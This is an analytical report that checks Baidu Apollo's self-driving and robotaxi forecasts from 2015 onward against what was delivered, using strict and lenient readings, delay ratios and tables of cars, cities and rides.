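# Baidu Apollo's self-driving forecasts and what was delivered

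## Who made the forecasts and how to check them

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, began research on self-driving cars in 2013, according to Monika's *Baidu Apollo Robotaxi deployed in Changsha offers “considerate” riding experience*. Since late 2015 its executives have publicly forecast when its cars would carry passengers, enter mass production or drive themselves on highways. Many of those dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what Baidu had on the road at the time. The comparison takes care because the forecasts were often loosely worded and the press reported them in several versions.

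Apollo is Baidu's self-driving programme. Baidu announced it in April 2017 and aimed for fully autonomous driving on highways and open city roads by 2020, according to Fortune's *Chinese Search Behemoth Baidu Set to Launch Self-Driving Car Technology in July* (2017). In July 2017 Baidu opened Apollo to carmakers and developers as a shared software platform and put the source code online. Apollo Go, called Luobo Kuaipao in Chinese, is Baidu's robotaxi service, which lets passengers hail a self-driving car through an app. By October 2026 it had a presence in 30 cities, some of them only for testing, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* in the Chinese newsletter 潮涌AI (2026).

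### Automation levels and safety operators

The usual scale for automation, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can handle every road and condition, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu kicks off test drive for Apollo 2.0-installed autonomous cars*. Baidu's forecasts mostly concern Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car drives itself in set conditions, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car completes trips without human help within a defined area or set of conditions.

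The automation level describes what the car can do, so a Level 4 car may still have staff inside. Xinhua's *Driverless taxis pilot carrying passengers in central China* (2019) classed Baidu's robotaxis in Changsha as Level 4. When Monika rode in one in August 2020, local rules required two employees in the front seats, a safety driver and a "navigator" who recorded problems and answered passengers' questions.

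A safety operator is an employee in the car who can take control or stop it. Chinese regulators have let companies remove this person in stages. China Daily's *Beijing Enters into Robotaxi Commercialization* (2023) lists the steps Beijing set out in 2021: staff in the driver's seat, then in the front passenger seat, then no staff in the car. Baidu has also used "fully driverless" for rides with an employee on board, so this report uses the term only for the last step. Remote staff may still assist at that step, and Baidu (2022) lists remote driving among its safety systems.

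### The forecasters

Of the four executives who matter most, only Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder, chairman and chief executive, has stayed in his post throughout. He was still answering questions about Apollo Go on the company's results call in November 2026.

Wang Jing, whom some English-language reports call Wang Jin, became general manager of Baidu's new self-driving unit in December 2015 and gave the first dated forecasts. He lost that post in March 2017 and announced his resignation the same month, effective in April (Yu, 2017, *Baidu SVP Wang Jin resigns to build own self driving startup*). His three-year forecast still had 20 months to run. He then founded the self-driving company JingChi.ai, and Baidu sued him over trade secrets in December 2017.

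Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, joined Baidu as president and chief operating officer in January 2017. On 1 March he merged its Level 4, Level 3 and connected-car units into one group under his own direction (Gasgoo, *What are those Baidu ex-big names in autonomous driving doing now?*). Apollo followed a month later. In July 2017 he told developers that the platform would keep improving over the next three years until it reached fully automated driving (Liao, 2017, *Baidu's Self-Driving Car Platform Apollo Will Be Open to Developers*). In May 2018 Baidu announced that he would give up his operating role in July for personal and family reasons but remain vice chairman of the board (Baidu, 2018).

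Zhang Yaqin was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019, and Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists autonomous driving among his responsibilities. Baidu announced his retirement seven months ahead. He retired 14 months before the end of 2020, Apollo's target date for handling highways and city streets.

Wang and Lu had both given up their management posts before the three-year forecast fell due in December 2018. Zhang was still president then but had left by the end of 2020. These departures make it hard to grade the three individually on what Baidu built after they left, since other people controlled the budget and the engineering by then. They do not excuse the company, which kept repeating the dates. They also do not matter for a forecast about the car industry as a whole, which no Baidu manager controlled.

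### Goals, production plans and predictions

Some of the statements were goals. "We have set a target to commercialize our operations in the next three years," Wang said in December 2015 (Meng 2015, *Baidu 'self-driving' cars to hit roads in 3 yrs*). Baidu misses a goal if it has not achieved it by the due date. This still counts as a miss for anyone who planned around the date, but it is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, because companies often set targets that they privately expect to miss.

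A production plan with a named partner is easier to check. In November 2017 Robin Li said that Baidu and the bus maker King Long would mass-produce self-driving minibuses and start small trials in late July 2018. Self-driving cars with the carmakers JAC, BAIC and Chery were to follow in 2019 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu will start small scale autonomous minibus trials in July next year*. Such a plan fails if the named partner has not built the vehicle by the date. Another company's vehicle does not count, so the Hongqi robotaxis that Baidu developed with the carmaker FAW in 2019 cannot fulfil a plan that names BAIC. "Mass production" is harder to check because Baidu's executives used the phrase without giving a number.

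Other forecasts were predictions about the world, whose outcome doesn't depend on who builds the cars. On the same day that he gave his three-year goal, Wang predicted that 80% of newly built cars would be self-driving in ten years, according to Science and Technology Daily (2015). In Meng's version, 80% would be "equipped with self-driving technologies". The first version was plainly wrong by December 2025, but the second might be right if ordinary driver assistance counts.

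Robin Li gave another example in March 2018, when he said it might take three to five years to put fully autonomous vehicles on highways and urban roads. Miao Wei, the industry minister, had said eight to ten years for large-scale commercial use. China Daily's *Self-driving cars may appear sooner than expected* (2018) quotes Li's reply: "We believe we might achieve that goal ahead of schedule." Li was treating a prediction about the world as something close to a company goal, so it is fair to check his statement both as a forecast and as a goal.

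### Measuring a delay

The delay is the time between a forecast's due date and the date the promised thing arrived. The delay ratio is the time actually taken, counted from the day of the forecast, divided by the time forecast. If F is the day of the forecast, D the due date and A the day of arrival, then:

- delay = A − D
- delay ratio = (A − F) / (D − F)

A ratio of 1 means the thing arrived exactly on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as forecast. The delay and the ratio can rank forecasts differently. A year's delay gives a ratio of 2 on a one-year forecast but only 1.2 on a five-year one. The one-year forecast is worse, even though customers waited equally long past the date. Ratios become erratic for forecasts made shortly before their due date, because a delay of a few weeks can double them. If the thing has still not arrived, both the delay and the ratio are minimums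 that grow with time.

Checking forecasts with vague dates requires a convention. The generous choice is to read "by 2020" as by 31 December 2020, and a range such as "three to five years" as five years.

The larger uncertainty is what would count as fulfilling a forecast. Baidu's executives rarely specified whether an employee would be in the car, whether passengers would pay, or how many vehicles they had in mind. Someone checking a forecast against only one reading could decide the verdict in advance by choosing that reading, so each forecast needs two. The strict reading gives the words their full meaning, as an ordinary listener would have understood them that day, and the lenient reading takes the least they can honestly mean.

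### A worked example: public rides within three years

Baidu set up its self-driving unit on 14 December 2015. A few days earlier, one of the company's cars had driven from its Beijing headquarters to the Olympic Forest Park and back, a trip of about 40 kilometres according to Xu's *Baidu Establishes Development of Autonomous Vehicle* (2015). Baidu said it would start offering the public rides in driverless cars within three years, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015). The forecast was therefore due on 14 December 2018.

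Other reports of the same announcement differ in ways that affect the result. Science and Technology Daily described the three-year plan as "commercial use". Xu added that the cars would go first to ten trial cities. A Reuters story, carried in *China's Baidu to develop self-driving buses within 3 years* (2015), reported that Baidu aimed to put self-driving buses on the road.

The Reuters version makes the lenient reading reasonable, because Baidu did have buses in time. Robin Li announced in July 2018 that the King Long minibus had entered production, but Baidu did not say then when services would begin, according to Caixin Global's *No Date Set for Baidu’s Plan to Put 100 Self-Driving Buses* (2018). The better date to use is about 1 November 2018, because by 22 November two minibuses had been giving rides to visitors in Beijing's Haidian Park for 21 days, according to *Baidu conducts trial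 operation of Apolong L4 autonomous bus in Beijing* (Monika, 2018). On this reading, Baidu met the forecast about six weeks early.

Looser readings of the promise test very little. In April 2018, visitors to a summit in Fuzhou could ride the minibus around a closed 400-metre circuit. In November 2016, according to the South China Morning Post's *Fleet of driverless Baidu cars takes to the road in Wuzhen*, Baidu offered conference delegates rides in 18 cars with monitoring staff in the drivers' seats. If the Wuzhen rides counted, Baidu would have kept a three-year promise in eleven months, but few people who heard the announcement can have understood it that way.

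Cars on public streets took longer. On 26 September 2019 Baidu began trial rides in Changsha for residents who applied online, using 45 robotaxis, each with a safety operator. From 19 April 2020 any eligible resident could call a car through Baidu's apps, still free and with an operator in the driver's seat, according to KrASIA's *Baidu opens robotaxi services to residents in Changsha*. Free rides do not fit the "commercial use" wording. Baidu first received permission to charge for robotaxi rides in March 2021, in the northern city of Cangzhou.

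The rides that opened on 2 May 2021 in Shougang Park, a former steelworks in western Beijing, are the most likely to mislead. Baidu's announcement, which China Internet Watch reproduces, called the service "fully driverless". The driver's seat was empty, but a Baidu spokeswoman confirmed to Shen (2021), in *Baidu to launch robotaxi service in Beijing suburb*, that an employee would sit in the passenger seat to ensure safety. The Associated Press found one there on the opening day. Its report, in The Independent's *Baidu rolls out paid driverless taxi service in Beijing* (2021), describes up to ten cars serving eight stops in about three square kilometres, at 30 yuan a ride. The Shougang Park service added payment and an empty driver's seat but was not fully driverless, so it belongs to the middle step of the Beijing scheme.

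On 8 August 2022, Baidu announced permits to run paid rides in Wuhan and Chongqing with none of its staff in the car. The service was limited to five cars in each city, in daytime only. Its small size does not count against the 2015 forecast of public rides, which set no number of cars or passengers.

| What counts as the promised ride | Date | Compared with 14 December 2018 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
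| Minibus rides for park visitors, Beijing | about 1 November 2018 | about six weeks early | just under 1 |
| Robotaxi rides for applicants, Changsha, with safety operator | 26 September 2019 | about 9 months late | about 1.3 |
| Robotaxi rides for app users, Changsha, with safety operator | 19 April 2020 | about 1 year 4 months late | about 1.4 |
| Paid rides in Shougang Park, employee in passenger seat | 2 May 2021 | about 2 years 5 months late | about 1.8 |
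| Fully driverless paid rides, Wuhan and Chongqing | August 2022 | about 3 years 8 months late | about 2.2 |

August 2022 seems the best date on a strict reading, because the Caixin report used the phrase "driverless cars", and a reader in 2015 probably wouldn't have pictured a car with an employee at the wheel. Someone who had read only that Baidu would put "self-driving cars on the roads" could reasonably accept the Changsha date. If the standard is Xu's ten trial cities, the robotaxi date would be later than Changsha's, because Apollo Go had carried passengers in only three cities as late as May 2021.

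A repeated forecast should be timed from its first statement. If an executive later gives the same number of years again, the due date has slipped by the time in between. *Baidu Again Promises Its Driverless Cars Are Coming Soon* (Cendrowski, 2016) reported that on 28 September 2016 Baidu's finance chief, Jennifer Li, told a conference that the company wanted its vehicle "commercialized in three years". Cendrowski took her to be repeating the 2018 date. Counted from the day she spoke, however, three years ended on 28 September 2019, two days after the Changsha trial began, and a nine-month delay disappears if free trial rides count as commercial.

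## Forecasts of self-driving cars and highway driving by 2018 to 2021

Between December 2015 and November 2018, Baidu and its partners forecast dates for mass-produced self-driving vehicles, for full autonomy on highways and city streets, and for cars from several named carmakers. The forecast for a minibus limited to designated areas was the most accurate, and those for the carmakers' passenger cars were the least accurate.

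| Forecast | Due | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production within five years | 14 December 2020 | Minibus, July 2018: about 2 years 5 months early | Missed |
| Apollo software for restricted areas | July 2017 | On time | On time |
| Apollo software for simple city roads | End of 2017 | Days late | Days late |
| Full autonomy on open city roads | End of 2020 | Changsha robotaxis with safety operators, September 2019: about 15 months early | Fully driverless rides, August 2022: about 1 year 7 months late |
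| Full autonomy on highways | End of 2020 | Wuhan airport rides, August 2023: about 2 years 8 months late | At least 2 years 8 months late |
| King Long minibus, production and trials | End of July 2018 | On time | Trials up to 3 months late |
| Cars with JAC (2019) and Chery (2020) | End of each year | Uncertain | Missed |
| Small batch of Hongqi cars | End of 2019 | On time | On time |
| Level 3 cars with BAIC | End of 2019 | Not delivered by October 2026 | Not delivered by October 2026 |
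| Level 4 cars with BAIC | End of 2021 | Robotaxi unveiled June 2021: on time | Mass production unproven |

### Mass production within five years

In December 2015 Baidu set a three-year date for public rides and a five-year date for mass production. Meng reported that the company intended to mass-produce the vehicles within five years, while Caixin Global reported that it would begin mass production in that time. Either way, the forecast fell due on 14 December 2020. Caixin Global's version is easier to meet, because the first few vehicles off a production line would satisfy it.

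The Reuters report, *China's Baidu to develop self-driving buses within 3 years*, applied the five-year date to buses, but a spokesman added that a passenger car under development with BMW "may also" go into mass production by then. Baidu and BMW ended their joint research less than a year later, in November 2016, because they disagreed about how to proceed, according to Fortune.

Wang Jing and Zhang Yaqin both repeated the five-year figure in June 2016. Wang told a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 June that Baidu would mass-produce autonomous vehicles in five years and wanted to launch them in several countries at once. Baidu had already said five years in December, so Wang's forecast made the date almost six months later, though *Baidu Wants to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the Masses by 2021* (Korosec, 2016) called it an escalation of the company's ambitions. Zhang also made the date later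 on 27 June, when he said Baidu aimed for commercial use in three years and mass production in five, according to Xinhua's *Baidu to produce driverless cars in five years* (2016).

Robin Li returned to the earlier date in November 2017. Fan (2017), in *Baidu self-driving tech hits road in '18*, reported that the company thought mass production was possible in 2020 and expected to achieve it ahead of schedule.

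Li was right if a minibus counts, because production of the King Long minibus began by July 2018, which gives a delay ratio of about 0.5. But Zhang's forecast concerned "driverless cars", and few people would have pictured a shuttle for parks and airports. The number of self-driving cars stayed small long after the due date. *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* (黄, 刘 and 张, 2024) reports that Wuhan had nearly 570 self-driving taxis and buses in regular operation at the end of March 2024. Even if a few hundred robotaxis count as mass production, they came years late. No Baidu-driven car of Level 3 or above was available to private buyers by December 2020, or for years afterwards.

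Part of the difficulty was that Baidu wanted to supply only the software, as Korosec noted, so its production forecasts depended on what manufacturers chose to make.

### The King Long minibus

Li's November 2017 forecast for the Apolong minibus was the most specific of the group. He named a manufacturer, set a deadline of the end of July 2018, and limited the forecast to "designated areas". By the time he declared the minibus in production that July, 100 had left King Long's factory in Xiamen, according to Gray's *This Chinese tech giant's latest gadget is... a bus*. The vehicle had no steering wheel or pedals. Baidu and King Long intended it for short trips at places such as airports and tourist sites, and named Beijing, Shenzhen, Xiongan, Wuhan and Pingtan among the first locations.

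Production therefore started on time, if 100 vehicles are enough to count as production. An ordinary car factory builds more than that in a day, but 100 is a respectable first run for a new kind of bus.

The start date of trial operation is less clear. On 1 November 2018, Baidu (2018) announced that the minibuses had been running in more than ten locations around China, and the rides in Beijing's Haidian Park began at about the same time. The trials were therefore at most three months late. Since the forecast was for eight and a half months, they would have taken up to about 1.4 times as long to start as forecast. If the April rides on a closed circuit in Fuzhou count as trial operation, the trials were not late.

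An earlier shuttle plan was more ambitious. Korosec reported in 2016 that Baidu wanted a self-driving shuttle on Chinese public roads by the end of 2018, starting with a limited route that would grow. Rides inside a park do not meet that goal, and it is uncertain whether any of the ten locations included a public road. Gardner Web's *China's Baidu Begins Robo-Taxi Tests* reports that Baidu was one of three companies that received permission in September 2019 to test self-driving shuttle buses in Wuhan.

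### The Apollo roadmap of April 2017

The roadmap Baidu published under Lu Qi covered driving ability rather than vehicles. *Baidu launches Apollo, opens self-drive platform* (Fan, 2017) set out its three steps. Baidu would open its technology for restricted environments in July 2017, share its technology for simple city roads towards the end of that year, and introduce full autonomy on highways and open city roads by 2020.

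Baidu took the first step on time, but the code it published that July could not yet do much. It could record how a person drove a car and replay the drive, according to Robohub's *Baidu’s self-driving tech plans revealed* (2017). Baidu planned to add the ability to identify nearby objects that November. Apollo 2.0, the version for simple city roads, followed in early January 2018, days after the deadline.

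Meeting these two dates was weak evidence that Baidu would meet the third, which required a system that worked on real roads. A company can publish software on schedule by releasing whatever is ready and leaving outside developers to find out how well it drives.

Baidu worded that step loosely. Electric Cars Report (2017) quoted its plan to "gradually introduce fully autonomous driving capabilities" on these roads "over time by 2020". This could mean that Baidu would start by 2020, in which case one service on one highway would be enough, or that it would finish by then, which would require cars able to use highways and city streets in general. "Capabilities" is also ambiguous, since the first two steps had delivered code to developers, and more code might technically count as the third.

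The promise has to mean more than another test drive, because Baidu had already tested its cars on highways and city roads in Beijing in December 2015, as Fan noted in the same article. Fan also summarised the plan in one sentence without the word "gradually", so many readers would have taken 2020 as a firm date. A fair test is whether passengers could ride in a self-driving car on at least one ordinary highway and one ordinary city road by 31 December 2020.

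Baidu's cars could drive themselves on city streets in Changsha, with a safety operator at the wheel. If "fully autonomous" means that nobody from Baidu is in the car, Baidu achieved it in August 2022, when it became the first company in mainland China to run completely driverless cabs on open roads, according to the South China Morning Post. By that definition, the delay is about 19 months and the ratio about 1.4. The Shougang Park service of May 2021 doesn't meet the definition because it had an employee on board.

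### Highway trips to two airports

Highway driving took longer, even on the lenient reading. On 25 August 2023, Baidu (2023) announced that Apollo Go had begun serving Wuhan Tianhe International Airport, 25 kilometres from the city centre. The company said this was the first time Chinese autonomous vehicles had connected urban roads and highways, so Baidu itself had no earlier service that did so. Only invited users could book at first, and Baidu planned to open the service to the public in September.

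The service launched about 32 months after the end of 2020. Baidu had forecast that it would take 3.7 years from April 2017, but it took 6.4 years, or 1.7 times as long. Counting from when the public gained access would add about a month to the delay.

It is unclear whether any Baidu staff were in the airport cars. Baidu called the service "driverless" and included Wuhan among five cities where its fully driverless fleet was operating, but it did not state in the announcement that the airport cars ran without staff. Hope (2023), in *Baidu Launches First Driverless Airport Rides in China*, used the same word without making clear whether staff were aboard. Baidu had also called the staffed cars in Shougang Park fully driverless, so the label is weak evidence that the airport cars were unstaffed.

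Later reports from Wuhan do not resolve the question either. On 27 February 2024, fully driverless Apollo Go cars crossed two bridges over the Yangtze, according to 环球网's *全无人自动驾驶“奔向”长江,萝卜快跑实现首次跨江通行* (2024). That April, Chen Zhuo, who ran Baidu's autonomous driving business, said the area Apollo Go had served before the crossings included the airport expressway, as 黄 and colleagues reported. Cars without staff were clearly on major roads in Wuhan by then, but Chen's remark does not show that they were also on the expressway.

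In Beijing, the evidence suggests that there was a person at the wheel. Apollo Go announced on 23 February 2024 that it had approval to carry passengers on the expressways to Daxing International Airport (Gabriella, *Baidu's Apollo Go permitted for passenger-carrying Robotaxi service to Beijing Daxing Airport*). The route includes about 40 kilometres of highway, with interchanges and toll booths that the cars handle themselves (China Daily, *Taking autonomous driving vehicles from Beijing E-Town to Daxing Airport*, 2024). Competitors Pony.ai, AutoX and WeRide received the same approval, and Pony.ai had already opened bookings.

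Pony.ai then moved on to paid trips. Its permit for these required staff in the driver's seat, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Paid Robotaxi Services Available at Beijing Daxing International Airport* (2024). Paid trials follow free demonstrations in Beijing's scheme, so Baidu's demonstration cars probably had at least as much supervision a few months earlier. The route's speed limit of 120 kilometres per hour helps explain the caution.

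In August 2025, a robotaxi service between Shanghai's Disney Resort and Pudong airport still kept an operator in the driver's seat because part of the route was highway, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Driverless robotaxi now connects Disney Resort and Pudong airport* (2025). Companies other than Baidu ran the service.

On the strict reading, Baidu's highway forecast could have come true no earlier than August 2023. If the Wuhan cars had staff on board, the delay is longer than 32 months.

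### Cars with JAC, Chery, FAW and Volvo

Robin Li did not say whether the "launch" of the passenger cars in his November 2017 timetable meant showing a prototype, starting tests or selling cars to the public. Zeng Zhiling of the consultancy LMC Automotive told Fan at the time that such vehicles needed more time and testing before mass production and large-scale commercial use.

Zeng was right about cars for sale. An official at BAIC's electric-car company told Wu (2025), in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*, that before December 2025 Chinese carmakers could not mass-produce, sell and operate a Level 3 car on public roads. The official said earlier "L3 licenses" only allowed tests on designated roads. BAIC had just received one of the new permits and had reason to stress how new it was, but Monika (2025), in *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars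 for limited public deployment*, also described the approvals as a regulatory first.

JAC and Chery therefore cannot have put a Level 3 car on ordinary sale in China by Li's dates. They may have built test cars with Baidu, which would satisfy a very lenient reading of his forecast. The same goes for Great Wall, which also had plans with Baidu in 2018.

The plan with FAW, the state-owned maker of Hongqi cars, went better because its first stage was modest. In November 2018 Baidu announced that a limited number of Level 4 Hongqi cars would start tests and pilot operations as early as 2019, at first in cities including Beijing and Changchun, with more cars in additional cities in 2020. FAW's chairman, Xu Liuping, expected large-scale production in 2020, according to Dai in *Baidu to start producing self-driving cars with FAW, Volvo*.

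The first stage arrived on time, because the 45 robotaxis that began trial rides in Changsha in September 2019 were Hongqi cars. According to Gardner Web, they operated within an area of about 70 square kilometres and initially covered about 50 kilometres of road, which was due to expand to about 135 kilometres the following summer. Baidu had planned more than 100 self-driving taxis for Changsha in 2019, so the opening fleet was less than half that size.

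Xu's forecast is harder to judge. The 45 cars in Changsha are far short of large-scale production, and it is not clear how many FAW built in 2020. Baidu's own wording was only "an increased number", which a few dozen extra cars would have satisfied.

In 2018 Baidu agreed with Volvo to develop fully autonomous electric cars for China, and Dai gave the schedule as "over the next few years". Eight years is longer than that phrase suggests, but the forecast included no date or quantity, so nobody could say when it had failed.

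### BAIC and the first Level 3 approvals

Baidu's agreement with BAIC, signed in autumn 2017, was more specific than Li's timetable. TechNode reported that the companies would mass-produce cars with Level 3 features around 2019 and fully autonomous Level 4 cars around 2021, with Baidu's technology at the core.

On 15 December 2025 China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 passenger cars, the Alpha S from BAIC's Arcfox brand and the Deepal SL03 from Changan. The approvals superficially match the Level 3 half of the forecast, six years late. Both cars may drive themselves only within a single lane on certain highways and urban expressways, at up to 80 kilometres per hour for the Arcfox and 50 for the Deepal. The Deepal can use the function only in congested traffic.

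But the Arcfox uses Huawei's driving system, as Wu reported, and BAIC has confirmed this, according to Pandaily's *Huawei’s First-Generation ADS Powers BAIC Arcfox Alpha S L3 Pilot Vehicles* (2025). Changan developed the Deepal's system itself. Baidu had forecast a BAIC car built around Baidu's software, so the approval cannot count as late delivery of that car.

The Arcfox would have been a limited success even with Baidu's software. Beijing issued the first three licence plates to a car-service company on 23 December 2025 (向, 2025, *北京发放首批L3级高速公路自动驾驶车辆专用号牌*). The driver must stay in the seat, and the system switches the function off outside the approved stretches of three expressways. Robotaxis had been using the same expressways to reach Daxing airport since 2024, at higher permitted speeds. Thirty Arcfox cars began a pilot on these expressways on 10 January 2026 (李, *自动驾驶出行图景加速“驶来”*).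 The pilot's initial rules barred the companies from selling the cars to consumers, who could only book rides in them (环球网, 2025).

The Level 4 half of the agreement, which promised mass production "around 2021", came closer to being fulfilled. Baidu and Arcfox unveiled a robotaxi, the Apollo Moon, in June 2021, but mass production requires much more than unveiling a car.

The Level 3 forecast was not even partly met. In October 2026 Changan and BAIC were still the only carmakers named as holding Level 3 approvals, and a second batch of pilots was under way, according to 中华网's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中 从“个案破冰”到“体系验证”* (2026). By then BAIC's Baidu-powered Level 3 car was nearly seven years overdue. Its delay ratio had passed 4, the highest of the dated forecasts in this group with a clear outcome.

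## Forecasts of robotaxi fleets, cities, rides and profit

Once Apollo Go was carrying passengers, Baidu's leaders began to forecast how large the service would grow. Baidu publishes its own counts of cars and cities and has changed what they include, so these forecasts are harder to check than they should be. On any ordinary reading, Baidu missed every target for cars and cities whose date has passed. Its forecasts of commercial use and of break-even in Wuhan came closer.

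| Forecast | Due | Position around the due date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cities in three years (January 2016) | January 2019 | No public robotaxi service | Reached after November 2021 |
| Large-scale commercial use in five years (September 2020) | September 2025 | 3.1 million rides a quarter | Arguably met |
| 3,000 cars (June 2021) | End of 2023 | Nearly 570 taxis and buses in Wuhan | No evidence of 3,000 |
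| 3 million users (June 2021) | End of 2023 | No user count | Very probably missed |
| 30 cities (June 2021) | End of 2023 | Probably 15 or fewer | October 2026, on a loose count |
| RT6 in service (July 2022) | End of 2023 | Not launched | Launched in 2024 |
| 1,000 cars in Wuhan (May 2024) | End of 2024 | Just over 1,000 worldwide in May 2025 | Probably missed |
| Break-even in Wuhan (May 2024) | End of 2024 | Not announced | Per vehicle, by August 2025 |
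| 65 cities (November 2021) | End of 2025 | Between 22 and 27 | 30 |
| 100 cities (November 2021) | End of 2030 | Still open | 30 |

### Cars and users

Baidu made its most detailed forecast on 17 June 2021, when it unveiled the Apollo Moon with Arcfox. It aimed for 3,000 robotaxis in two years, and for three million users in 30 cities by 2023, according to *Baidu's robotaxi users to hit 3 million by 2023* (Li Fusheng, 2021). That summer Baidu restated the two-year period as two to three years, which moved the deadline to mid-2024.

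Baidu had far fewer than 3,000 cars by either date. In May 2025 it reported a worldwide fleet of over 1,000. Arcfox alone was supposed to build 1,000 Apollo Moons in three years, but it probably built fewer, because 1,000 Moons would have made up nearly all of the May 2025 fleet, which also included newer models.

Baidu gave no fleet total in its August 2026 results, but its ride figures allow a rough estimate. It provided 3.1 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 34,000 a day. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) gives a peak of 20 rides per car per day in Wuhan. If cars in every city matched that rate, Baidu would have needed about 1,700 of them. The true figure could be lower if cars had become busier since that peak, or well above 1,700 if most cars gave fewer rides.

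The target of three million users is harder to check because Baidu reports the number of rides but not how many people took them. A straight line through its published quarterly figures gives about 3.4 million rides between July 2021 and June 2023. Three million different users by then would mean that hardly anyone rode twice. By the end of 2023 the total was probably around five million rides, which would still be fewer than two per user. Baidu could have met the target by counting people who had only registered, but few readers would have understood "users" that way.

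Baidu unveiled the RT6, a cheaper robotaxi, in July 2022 and said it would join Apollo Go in 2023. Robin Li said the lower cost would let the company deploy tens of thousands of vehicles across China, but he gave no date. 潮涌AI dates the RT6's launch to 2024, a year later than forecast. In May 2024 Baidu planned to have 1,000 cars in Wuhan by the end of that year. It very probably fell short, because its whole fleet, including cars in other cities, had only just passed 1,000 five months after the deadline.

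### Ten, 65 and 100 cities

In January 2016, before it had a service, Baidu was talking to city authorities and planned to launch autonomous cars in ten Chinese cities within three years, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A New Player Is Entering The Driverless Car Race* (Chew, 2016). When the three years ended in January 2019, the Changsha robotaxi trial was still eight months away. Baidu's minibuses were already running in more than ten locations, but several of those may have been in the same city.

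Apollo Go was in only five cities in November 2021, according to NBC San Diego. Reaching ten cities therefore took at least 1.9 times as long as Baidu had forecast.

That same month, Robin Li set a much larger target in an internal letter that became public, saying Apollo Go would expand to 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030. The 2025 target meant thirteen times as many cities in four years. He repeated both numbers at a developer conference on 27 December, according to DoNews's *李彦宏谈萝卜快跑* (2021).

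Apollo Go had reached 22 cities by October 2025, and DoNews still reported 22 in mid-January 2026. By May 2026 it had reached 27. At the end of 2025, Baidu was therefore in between a third and about two-fifths of the 65 cities it had forecast. In June 2021 it had forecast 30 cities by the end of 2023. It reached 30 in October 2026, about two years and ten months late, for a delay ratio of about 2.1.

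### What Baidu counts as a city

Even those results overstate Baidu's progress, because Baidu loosened its definition of a city after making the forecasts. In November 2021, the five cities were places where people could hail a car through the app. Baidu now reports a "global footprint", which can include a city long before anyone there can book a ride.

Service in a new city normally starts with road tests, followed by public rides with staff on board, and later by paid and fully driverless rides. 潮涌AI notes that the 30 cities are at different stages of this process, and that Baidu must build demand, obtain permits and set up maintenance again in each one.

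Baidu's global expansion includes places where it was only testing. Baidu (2026) listed fully driverless commercial operations in Dubai, fully driverless testing on Hong Kong's Airport Island, and open-road testing in London and Switzerland.

Baidu's release gives no breakdown by stage, so a strict recount has to rely on the cities Baidu has described individually. That recount gives seven cities. Baidu had fully driverless cars in five Chinese cities, including Wuhan, in August 2023. It began fully driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, according to DoNews, and had done the same in Dubai by August.

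Wuhan's place among the seven cities is doubtful, because Baidu stopped taking orders there after many of its cars stalled on 31 March 2026. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could book rides again in three districts in August. But 潮涌AI reported that in November local officials told residents Apollo Go was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial trials.

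Six or seven is probably too low an estimate of today's total, since Baidu may have removed staff from its cars in more mainland cities after 2023. It may also be too high, since the five cities of 2023 may not all have had paid rides. Either way, the number of cities with a paid, fully driverless service is likely far below 30.

A milder reading, between these two, is that the 65-city target meant cities in China. All five cities in 2021 were Chinese, so someone who heard the target might have assumed this. FintecDaily puts Apollo Go's mainland total at about 20.

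### The pace needed for 2030

Apollo Go must add 70 cities in the 50 months after October 2026, or about 17 a year, to reach 100 by 31 December 2030. It added eight in the year to October 2026. At that pace, it would have about 63 cities at the end of 2030 and reach 65, the target for 2025, in early 2031.

Apollo Go grew from 22 cities to 30 in a year, an increase of 36%. If it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would instead reach about 109 cities over the full 50 months, and Baidu would meet the target a few months early.

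The recent figures fit the slower projection better. Apollo Go went from 27 cities in May 2026 to 28 in August and 30 in October, a rate of about seven a year, with no acceleration. A partnership covering several countries could still add many cities quickly, especially if a few test cars are enough for a city to count. The 100-city target looks unlikely on the loose definition, and on the strict one Baidu would need roughly fourteen times the seven cities known to have a fully driverless fleet.

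### Rides per quarter

Baidu seems never to have set a numerical target for rides, although rides are the best measure of how much people use the service. The closest is its 2021 target of three million users. The table lists the ride figures with the city count that Baidu reported at about the same time.

| Quarter | Rides | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 115,000 | 5 |
| Q3 2022 | 474,000 | – |
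| Q2 2023 | 714,000 | – |
| Q2 2024 | about 0.9 million (estimate) | – |
| Q3 2024 | about 1.0 million (estimate) | – |
| Q1 2025 | 1.4 million | 15 |
| Q2 2025 | over 2.2 million | 16 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.1 million | 22 |
| Q4 2025 | about 3 million (estimate) | – |
| Q1 2026 | 3.2 million | 27 |
| Q2 2026 | no quarterly figure | 28 |
| Q3 2026 | no quarterly figure | 30 |

The two estimates for 2024 come from growth rates. Baidu (2025) reported growth of 148% for the second quarter of 2025, and China Daily reported 212% for the third. The estimate for the end of 2025 comes from running totals, which rose from about 17 million rides in November 2025 to about 22 million in April 2026.

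The table also mixes different kinds of rides. Baidu's figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 are for fully driverless rides. The 115,000 rides of 2021 all had an employee in the car, because Baidu had no permits for paid rides without one until August 2022. Fully driverless rides have therefore grown even faster than the figures in the table.

Rides rose by less than half between mid-2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then roughly tripled over the next year. They then levelled off at a little over three million a quarter. The Wuhan stoppage cannot have caused this, because it began on the last evening of the first quarter of 2026. The Spring Festival holiday may have reduced rides in that quarter.

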